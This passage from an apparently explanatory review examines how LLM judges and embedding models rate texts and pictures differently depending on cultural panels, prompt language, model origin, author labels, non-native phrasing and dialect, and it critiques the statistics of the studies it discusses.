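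Without Jina, six of the ten models in the Chinese group are English versions of BGE. Model origin is a poor stand-in for training data here, since an English model from Beijing may have been trained on much the same text as one from California. The paper gives only group averages, so readers can't recalculate the gaps with the models sorted correctly.

### Would a random grouping do as well?

Any two groups of models will differ somewhat, and the researchers report no margins of error and no test of whether a gap of −0.109 is unusually large. They could have split the 22 models at random into groups of 12 and 10 many times and counted how often the gap was at least as large.

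Shuffling the country labels among individual models would still overstate the evidence for an effect of country, because the seven BGE models come from the same developers and probably behave alike. It would be safer to shuffle the labels among the five developers, but there are only ten ways to split five developers into a group of three and a group of two. Even if the real split gave the largest gap of all ten, a random split would match it one time in ten, so five developers are too few to show a convincing effect.

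Yavuz and colleagues argue that the gaps can't be random noise because related aspects, such as fluency, conciseness and quality, move together. But noise would also make them move together, because human raters gave these aspects similar scores. Classifiers trained on those scores will tend to make similar errors, especially when they all use the same embeddings.

The subjectivity gap on the Palestine texts is the most credible result, since both groups scored the same texts. It may matter to anyone building a news classifier on embeddings, because switching embedding models could shift the average scores. It is weak evidence of how a chatbot from the same company as an embedding model would grade an article.

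### Two panels and 626 pictures

Lee and colleagues compared judges with viewers from the United States and mainland China. They used an image generator to produce 626 pictures of food, clothing and buildings, half American and half mainland Chinese, in matched pairs, such as a celebratory meal in each country. Judges and viewers rated from 1 to 5 how appealing or suitable something in each picture was. Their answers might differ because, for example, many Americans associate a convenience-store dinner with low quality, whereas in China it can mean a fresh and reliable meal.

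Five American and five Chinese raters answered every question. All were between 24 and 30 and familiar with both cultures, which probably made the panels more alike than randomly chosen Americans and Chinese would be. Agreement within each panel was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The two panels' scores had a correlation of −0.12, and their average scores for the same picture were 1.77 points apart.

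The overall correlation is negative because each panel preferred pictures from its own culture. On average, the American panel rated the American pictures 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, and the Chinese panel rated the Chinese pictures 0.85 points higher than the American ones. Within groups of similar pictures, the panels agreed weakly on which were better, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.39.

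The researchers chose questions likely to divide Americans and Chinese. For example, they dropped a picture of instant noodles when both panels gave it similar scores in a trial. So the figures also don't measure how much the two groups disagree in general.

### Why the judges seem to side with the Chinese panel

Three American judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three Chinese ones (GLM-5, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash) then rated every picture under ten different prompts. These are their mean absolute errors against each panel:

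| Pictures | Error against the American panel | Error against the Chinese panel |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

The judges' scores were 0.34 points closer to the Chinese panel's overall, entirely because of the Chinese pictures. This is largely because the judges rarely gave low scores, rather than because they preferred Chinese taste. Depending on the model, 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2.

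A judge that gives every picture a 4 can appear to share Chinese taste, even though it doesn't distinguish between pictures. If the American panel gives the convenience-store dinner a 1.5 and the Chinese panel gives it a 4.5, the judge's score is 2.5 points from the American score and 0.5 from the Chinese one.

The American panel gave an average of 2 or less to 213 pictures, and the Chinese panel agreed on only 39 of them. The Chinese panel rated the other 174 higher, and these make up nearly half of the 360 contested pictures. If the researchers had chosen more pictures that the Chinese panel disliked and the Americans enjoyed, the same generous judge would have seemed to share American taste. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the judge's lean depends on which panel is more lenient about the contested pictures.

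The published averages imply that the American panel gave the Chinese pictures between about 2.0 and 2.8 on average, at least a point below the judges' average of 3.84. The lower limit follows from the judges' error of 1.83. The upper limit follows because the Americans rated the American pictures 2.20 points higher, and the scale stops at 5. Judges that hardly ever give a 1 or a 2 can't match a panel with an average this low.

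The judges rated the American pictures 0.16 points higher than the Chinese ones, which may reflect a preference of their own. The American panel also favoured the American pictures, but by a much larger margin.

The researchers repeated the test with 60 real photographs. On the study's measure, the judges leaned towards the Chinese panel by 0.18 on the Chinese photographs, compared with 0.44 on the generated pictures of the same things. On the American photographs, they leaned towards the American panel by 0.39. The average across both sets was a lean of about 0.1 towards the American panel, the opposite direction from the main result. The judges still leaned towards the Chinese panel only on Chinese subjects, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, but the overall lean evidently depends on the choice of pictures.

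### What the judge's origin adds

Across all the pictures, the Chinese models leaned towards the Chinese panel by about 0.10 points more than the American models did. The lean is a judge's error against the American panel minus its error against the Chinese panel. By comparison, the panels were 1.77 points apart.

The average difference of 0.10 combines two opposite effects. On the Chinese pictures, the American models' errors were 1.74 against the American panel and 1.00 against the Chinese panel, a lean of 0.74 towards the Chinese panel. The Chinese models' errors were 1.92 and 0.88, a lean of 1.04, which is 0.30 more. On the American pictures, the Chinese models must have leaned about 0.1 more towards the American panel than the American models did, since the overall average is 0.10.

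Slightly more generous scoring would produce this pattern, but national loyalty wouldn't. Each panel gave higher scores to the pictures from its own culture, so a judge that adds a little to every score moves towards the Chinese panel on the Chinese pictures and towards the American panel on the American ones. The correlations support this explanation, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation, and the effect of origin was no longer significant (p = 0.52) when Lee and colleagues used correlation instead of error. The paper doesn't give average scores by origin, which would settle the question.

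The individual models don't divide neatly by country either. The table shows the lowest error each judge achieved with any of the ten prompts.

| Judge | Origin | American pictures, American panel | American pictures, Chinese panel | Chinese pictures, American panel | Chinese pictures, Chinese panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1.26 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
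| Llama 4 Scout | US | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 0.94 |
| GLM-5 | China | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | China | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | China | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.54 | 0.68 |

Of the six models, the Chinese model GLM-5 came closest to the American panel on American pictures, and the American model GPT-5.5 was furthest from that panel on Chinese pictures. Someone who wanted to match American taste would do better to test the models than to choose one by country.

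The small p-value that Lee and colleagues report for the 0.10 difference (about 4 in 10 million) doesn't establish that Chinese and American models differ in general, because it accounts for the number of pictures but not for the small number of models, three from each country. Six models can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, so, as with the embedding models, even the most extreme split would occur by chance one time in ten.

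### Telling the judge whose taste to use

If judges default to one culture's taste, a user might hope to correct this in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tried persona prompts, in which they told the judge to answer as a member of a particular group would. In the short version, they told the judge that it was American or Chinese and should draw on that culture's values. In the longer one, they added an age and the social media that such a person uses.

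Personas helped somewhat. The judge's error against the panel from the picture's culture was 0.81 when the persona matched that culture and 1.09 when it didn't. Adding the extra detail or writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English made almost no difference. But on the Chinese pictures, five of the six judges, all except Llama 4 Scout, stayed closer to the Chinese panel even when they were told to answer as an American.

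The researchers also showed the judges five pictures with a panel's ratings, one for each score from 1 to 5, before asking for a verdict. On the Chinese pictures, the share of 1s and 2s stayed at 11% to 13% and the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points, although the examples should have led the judges to use the whole scale. The judges' scores on these pictures moved slightly further from the American panel's. Whether the example ratings came from Americans or Chinese made little difference.

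Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges have two separate faults: they avoid low scores, and they default to Chinese norms on these pictures. The evidence for the second fault is that the judges still leaned toward Chinese norms under an American persona, even though they gave more low scores. But on the 213 pictures that the Americans disliked, even the most effective American persona raised the share of low ratings to only 22% to 27%. Most of the first fault remained, so it could still explain much of the lean.

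The correlations are better evidence for a separate default, since all six judges correlated more closely with the Chinese panel than with the American one. Scoring everything one point too high would not produce this result, but failing to tell a 1 from a 3 might, because a judge would then miss distinctions at the bottom of the scale, which the American panel used more. Asking the judges which of two pictures is better would avoid this problem, because a pairwise comparison has no low scores.

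### From pictures to texts

Model judges are probably reluctant to give low scores to writing too, since those in the African study scored the Xichangana stories far higher than local raters did. A judge with this reluctance will look biased against any panel that strongly dislikes some texts, whatever the panel's country.

The panels' disagreement is less certain to carry over to judgements of text quality, because the raters were assessing the meal or the outfit, not the quality of the picture. A critic can think a story about a bad meal is well written. Cultural norms of this kind should matter most when a rubric covers whether a character's behaviour is believable or a setting is appealing, and least when it covers grammar or structure.

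Pictures need no translation, which is an advantage for this research because the researchers could change the language of the prompt without changing the picture. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each panel separately, which would be just as useful for stories.

### Origin and language in political writing

Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese and American models but varied language and origin together. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) tested all four combinations of the two. They had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports, plots for novels and other texts on 60 political issues, half related to China and half to the United States. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese.

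Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each text was supportive, critical or neutral towards the issue, with finer grades in between. Its labels matched human labels about equally well in both languages, with an F1 of about 0.8. The table shows the percentage of supportive texts minus the percentage of critical ones, calculated from the published results.

| Model | China-related issues, in English | China-related issues, in Chinese | US-related issues, in English | US-related issues, in Chinese |
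|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On the China-related issues, the language a model wrote in affected how supportive it was more than the country it was built in. Switching from English to Chinese made every model more supportive, by 17 to 43 points. The two Chinese models were on average 9 points more supportive than the American ones in English, and 24 points more in Chinese. American models writing in Chinese were therefore more supportive, on average, than Chinese models writing in English.

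On the US-related issues, switching to Chinese made the American models a little more supportive and the Chinese models more critical. Lim and Röttger write that models in general criticise the United States more in Chinese. This is true of some sensitive issues, such as Taiwan, but not of the American models' totals.

These totals are only a rough guide to a model's attitude to a country. The US-related issues include closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a text that supports this is not pro-American. Lim and Röttger's own comparison avoids the problem by measuring how much the mix of stances changes on each issue, regardless of direction. On their scale, where 0 means no change, language had an average effect of 0.066 and origin 0.056. The difference is statistically significant but small, so neither factor can be ignored.

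The study measures what models write, not how they grade. A model that writes warmly about Chinese policy might also give higher marks to articles that praise it, or it might judge only the prose. In other experiments, models from different countries nearly agreed about statements with no named author, which suggests that differences in their own writing don't always affect their judgements. The language of the prompt also had little effect on the scores in *Jury Duty*, but the pictures of food and clothing used there are less political than Taiwan, so language may matter more for news.

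### State media in the training data

An American model may write more favourably about China in Chinese because of the Chinese text in its training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments that control their media influence models through their training text. This can happen without any contact between the government and the developer. State outlets publish a great deal of text, other sites copy it, and it ends up in collections of web pages that companies anywhere can use.

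Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports an audit of 38 countries that fits this account. Few people outside each country speak its main language, so most text in that language comes from the country itself. The researchers asked GPT-5.5, in that language and in English, about the country's politics, and counted how often the local-language answer was more favourable to those in power. They found that this happened more often where the media were less free.

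A comparison between countries can't prove that state media are the cause, because countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. People there may also write favourably about the government out of caution, without copying state media. But the pattern appears within a single American model, so the model's origin can't explain it.

According to Messing, one of the paper's authors, the original audits date from 2023 and 2024. In a follow-up, newer models were much better at completing phrases from state-coordinated media when given only the first half. In Lim and Röttger's study, the two Chinese models were more supportive on China-related issues than the two American ones in both English and Chinese, so a model's origin still seems to matter for political writing, as well as language.

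If these effects extend to grading, an American judge working in Chinese might mark a political article differently than it would in English. The newspaper choosing between a Chinese and an American judge could check this by having both grade a few dozen of its own articles, once with Chinese prompts and once with English ones. It could then see which of the four combinations came closest to its readers' ratings.

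## What changes when the judge is told where the author comes from

Chinese and American models give nearly the same ratings to political statements when the prompt doesn't identify the author, even though they write differently about politics. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested two American models (OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 2), a Chinese one (DeepSeek Reasoner) and a French one (Mistral Large). When the prompt named "a person from China" as the author, all four gave lower ratings, and the Chinese model's fell the most.

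### Ten labels for the same statement

Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, renewable energy and the war in Gaza. The prompt asked for the right position to hold on the topic. All four models then rated, from 0 to 1, how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements, and added a short explanation.

The four models each rated every statement ten times, with a different prompt each time. One prompt named no author. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models, identified by name and country. This gave 192,000 ratings, all from prompts in English.

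Without a label, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Germani and Spitale see this as evidence that models don't carry the national politics of their developers. But the statements were mostly moderate, and models that agree with a moderate statement can still disagree on more divisive ones. On Taiwan's sovereignty, where the statements diverged, DeepSeek's average agreement without a label was 91.7% with its own statements and 56.26% with Grok's.

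The label "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.18 percentage points on average, compared with no label. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.43 points, Grok's by 14.22, Mistral's by 4.51 and o3-mini's by 2.64. Mistral's fall was not statistically significant, although o3-mini's smaller one was. This can happen because the test compares the ranks of the ratings, so a few ratings that drop to zero can lower the average without producing a significant result.

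Taiwan and Ukraine together account for half of DeepSeek's overall fall in agreement. Its agreement fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.17 on Gaza, so the average for the three international politics topics implies a fall of about 51 points on Taiwan, from roughly 79% to 28%. On the other 21 topics, the average fall was about 3.6 points.

On Gaza, nationality had a small effect in the opposite direction. DeepSeek and Mistral gave higher agreement scores to statements attributed to "a person from China" (by 1.17 and 0.9 points) and lower scores to those attributed to an American (by 1.47 and 1.78 points).

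### From 85% to 0%

One of Grok's statements is an argument, based on democracy and self-determination, that Taiwan is a sovereign, independent state. When told the author was "a person", DeepSeek gave it 85% and noted that it overlooked the complexities of the One-China policy, under which Taiwan is part of China. When told the author was "a person from China", DeepSeek gave the same text 0%. Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should follow the One-China principle and so would not support independence.

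Germani and Spitale describe similar cases on other topics:

| Judge | Position of the statement | Rating for "a person" | Rating with a nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Taiwan is independent | 85% | China: 0% |
| DeepSeek | The press should be free from government control | 95% | China: 20% |
| DeepSeek | Ukraine is right and Russia is to blame | 95% | China: 15% |
| Grok 2 | Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | 95% | United States: 0% |

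These cases are much more extreme than the averages because the researchers chose them as illustrations, but they help explain what the label does.

Germani and Spitale call the pattern an anti-Chinese bias, which could mean that the models have learned a prejudice against Chinese people from their training text. In that case, the label should lower ratings whatever the statement says. The researchers favour another explanation, in which the model treats people as sharing their government's position and marks down statements that don't fit it. Ratings should then fall only when the statement conflicts with the official line, and this should happen with other nationalities too.

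The differences between topics mostly fit the second explanation. The Chinese label had no visible effect on ratings for environmental topics. Among the topics about information, it lowered DeepSeek's ratings on media freedom but not on health misinformation or the regulation of social media. The healthcare example shows the same mechanism applied to an American. But ratings for Chinese authors also fell on pandemic policy and public health, where a conflict with the official line is less obvious, so general prejudice may explain part of the effect.

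The models' explanations are weaker evidence than this pattern. The prompt asked for the rating before the explanation, so the explanation may only justify a number the model had already produced. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a study of hidden cues, found that an author's stated age changed judges' verdicts, although their explanations almost never mentioned age.

DeepSeek's training may also contribute. The model rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 50% with no label, and 0% when the prompt said that DeepSeek itself, "a LLM from China", had written it. Any mention of China may lead the model to apply the official Chinese position, whoever the author is. This could explain why DeepSeek's ratings fell the most, but not why Grok's fell too.

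Researchers could separate prejudice from expectation by putting the Chinese label on statements for and against Taiwan's independence. If the cause is prejudice, both ratings should fall, but if it is an expectation about what Chinese authors would argue, the rating of the statement against independence should stay the same or rise. Either explanation is bad for a Chinese dissident, because the judge rates their argument lower than it would rate the same argument from someone else.

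### Agreement is not quality

The prompt had the models rate how much they agreed with a statement, not how good it was. A judge could disagree with an essay on Taiwan and still find it well written. In the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Germani says the lower ratings appeared even when the argument was "logical and well-written", but the models never rated logic or writing separately.

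The figures above come from the May 2025 preprint of the study, which *Science Advances* published that November. The university's summary of the journal version describes the same pattern, with DeepSeek's agreement falling by "up to 75 percent" on topics such as Taiwan. In the preprint's example the rating fell to zero, so the two probably refer to different comparisons. The four models date from November 2024 to January 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

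### A Chinese surname and newer judges

In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Popov, an economist at Cardiff University, tested newer judges and asked them about the quality of the writing. He took four of his own unpublished texts and changed only the filename in the prompt, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Three judges scored each version 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows the average score under "Chen" minus the average under "Sergey".

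| Judge | Teaching assignment | Book extract | Article on junior chess | Exam answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.21 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.22 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.11 | −0.35 | +0.01 | +0.24 | −0.05 |

Popov calls an anti-Asian bias "borderline visible" because the two averages of −0.05 are statistically significant, but that significance applies only to the four texts tested. If those texts are treated as a sample of texts in general, the margin of error for Claude and Gemini is nearly 0.4 points either way. The results therefore don't show that either judge generally marks down authors called Chen. According to the published figures, all three judges also gave higher scores under "Chen" than under a filename with no name, by 0.03 to 0.20 points.

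The effect of a name varied from text to text. Gemini scored the book extract 0.35 points lower under "Chen" and the exam answer 0.24 points higher. The average effect was small, but the name could decide whether a particular text passes a cut-off. Popov repeated the experiment with 90 texts by language models and more labels, including "Catherine", and again found that the effect of a label depends partly on the text. For Claude, only about 18% of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts.

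This is not a replication of Germani and Spitale's study, because the surname Chen doesn't establish an author's nationality and none of the texts took a position on Taiwan or Ukraine. If the large effects come from expectations about an author's politics, a chess article should produce little effect. Newer judges could still treat a political essay by "a person from China" the way DeepSeek did.

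People also respond to authors' names. Popov cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees rated the same economics paper as more novel, more relevant and more clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

### When the writing itself reveals the author's background

Even without a label, a judge can pick up an author's background from their phrasing. Researchers have studied this mostly with essays by people writing in a second language.

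Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English, including 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages. Trained raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Gayed had a version of Google's Gemma 3, trained on 480 other TOEFL essays, score all 12,100 from 0 to 5 without telling it the writers' first languages.

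Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It moved 48% of the Japanese speakers' high-band essays down to medium, compared with 14% of the German speakers'. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain the gap, since Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number.

Part of the gap could still be justified, because each band covers a range of quality. The human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' essays may be nearer the top of each band. The last column below is a rough estimate of the gap this would produce even with an unbiased judge. It assumes that human scores in each group follow a bell curve fitted to the published share of essays in each band.

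| Human band | Judge's gap, European minus East Asian languages | Gap expected from broad bands |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | about 0 |
| Medium | 0.33 | about 0.1 |
| High | 0.30 | about 0.2 |

Errors by the human raters would add to the expected gap. When a group usually scores well, its essays in the low band are more likely to have been rated too harshly. The two effects together might explain the gap in the high band, but probably not all of it in the other two bands.

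Gayed can't show whether human raters share the model's bias, because the raters' bands are the standard for measuring it. If the raters were too hard on Japanese speakers, the model's true bias would be larger than it appears in the table. Gayed recommends comparing the model with the raters' original scores, which the public data leave out, or having new raters score a sample. A 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, which Gayed cites, found that a version of GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers more than the three other groups it tested, so the pattern is not unique to Gemma.

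A more controlled approach is to write the same answer in different styles. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) wrote answers to 60 questions in standard English, then rewrote each in three ways, with grammar errors, in informal language, and with typical non-native phrasing. One non-native version of a maths answer reads "2x is becoming 8". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to grade only the content and ignore the style.

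On the 20 essay questions, Llama deducted 1.35 points for non-native phrasing and 1.90 for informal language, while Qwen deducted 0.90 and 1.20. The penalties were much smaller in maths and programming, where a judge can check the answer. Llama is American and Qwen is Chinese, and both failed to follow the instruction, so this fault doesn't depend on where the developer is based.

Jadhav and colleagues wrote the altered versions themselves. An awkward rewrite can make an argument harder to follow, which would justify part of the penalty. Human graders scored the content of each question's answer, not the four versions separately, so the study doesn't show whether people would deduct as much. A few teachers grading the same essays under the same instructions would be enough to find out.

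### Does the judge need to recognise the author?

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues asked GPT-4o to guess whether the writers of about 5,600 American school essays were native speakers of English and, in a separate session, to score the essays. The guesses were right 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the essay topic.

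Calling every writer a native speaker would have been right more often overall than GPT-4o was, because 90% of them were native speakers. GPT-4o beat this rule on only one of the six topics, distance learning, where it was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the rule. That topic had two thirds of all the non-native writers, so it is also the best test of the six.

Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had identified them correctly. This doesn't show that recognising the writers caused the larger errors, because writers who are easy to identify probably have more unusual phrasing, which could affect the score directly. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o was too harsh. Some of the average errors in the main analysis are negative, so the errors must be signed, but the paper doesn't say whether a positive error means a score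 was too high or too low.

### Dialect

African American Language, also called African American English, has its own consistent grammar, which a judge may mistake for errors. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers converted from mainstream English into the dialect, using rules based on its grammar and sounds. The models' accuracy in picking the better of two answers fell by 4 percentage points on average, and all 17 gave higher scores to the mainstream versions.

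The result did not hold for texts written by people. The researchers also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts, each with a text in the dialect, mostly a tweet, and a human translation into mainstream English. Nine models preferred the dialect, six preferred mainstream English and two showed no clear preference. In the first test, the mainstream texts were the originals and a program produced the dialect versions, while in the second the tweets were the originals. Some models may therefore prefer original texts to translations. The second test also left out the prompt that models normally get with each text, so neither result settles the question.

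*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models favoured standard English when continuing real tweets in African American English. This doesn't show that a chatbot would grade an essay in the dialect unfairly, because choosing how to continue a text is different from grading it. To compare model judges with human graders, researchers would need speakers of the dialect to grade the same texts, since other readers may share the model's prejudice.

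### Hiding the author

The obvious remedy for label effects is blind judging: removing anything that identifies the author before the judge sees the text, including the name, nationality, employer, biography, filenames and other metadata. *Prestige over merit* (2025), a review of earlier audits, describes an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers. It reports that language models rated papers higher under the names of prominent men and elite institutions than they rated the same papers without names.

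Blind judging also reduces self-preference in at least one setting. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models assess sets of story requirements that models had chosen from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true, but they showed no self-preference when the labels were removed.

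The University of Zurich recommends running the judge twice, with and without the source label. The difference between the two grades shows how much the label affects the grade of a particular text, which is useful because Popov's results varied so much between texts. As with the names of news outlets, the final grade should usually come from the run without the label, unless the judgement depends on who is writing.

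Even without a label, a text can reveal where its author comes from. A story about a roadside tea stall in Dhaka hints at its author's origin, and a writer may state theirs outright in an essay about growing up in Taipei. An editor could have a model rewrite every text in standard English first, but the judge would then be grading the rewrite. For fiction written in dialect, the rewrite would also remove part of what makes the writing good.

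Hiding the author's background could make some grades less fair. If the prompt doesn't say that a narrator speaks African American Language, the judge might count grammar that is correct in that dialect as mistakes. The dialect studies above didn't test this, but a researcher could by adding one sentence about the dialect to the prompt and comparing the judge's grades with those given by readers who speak it.

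In the essay studies, the judges weren't given the students' names or nationalities, but gaps between groups still appeared, so a school that grades blind would still need to check for them. It could have several teachers, including some who share the students' first languages, regrade a sample of essays from each language group without seeing the judge's scores.
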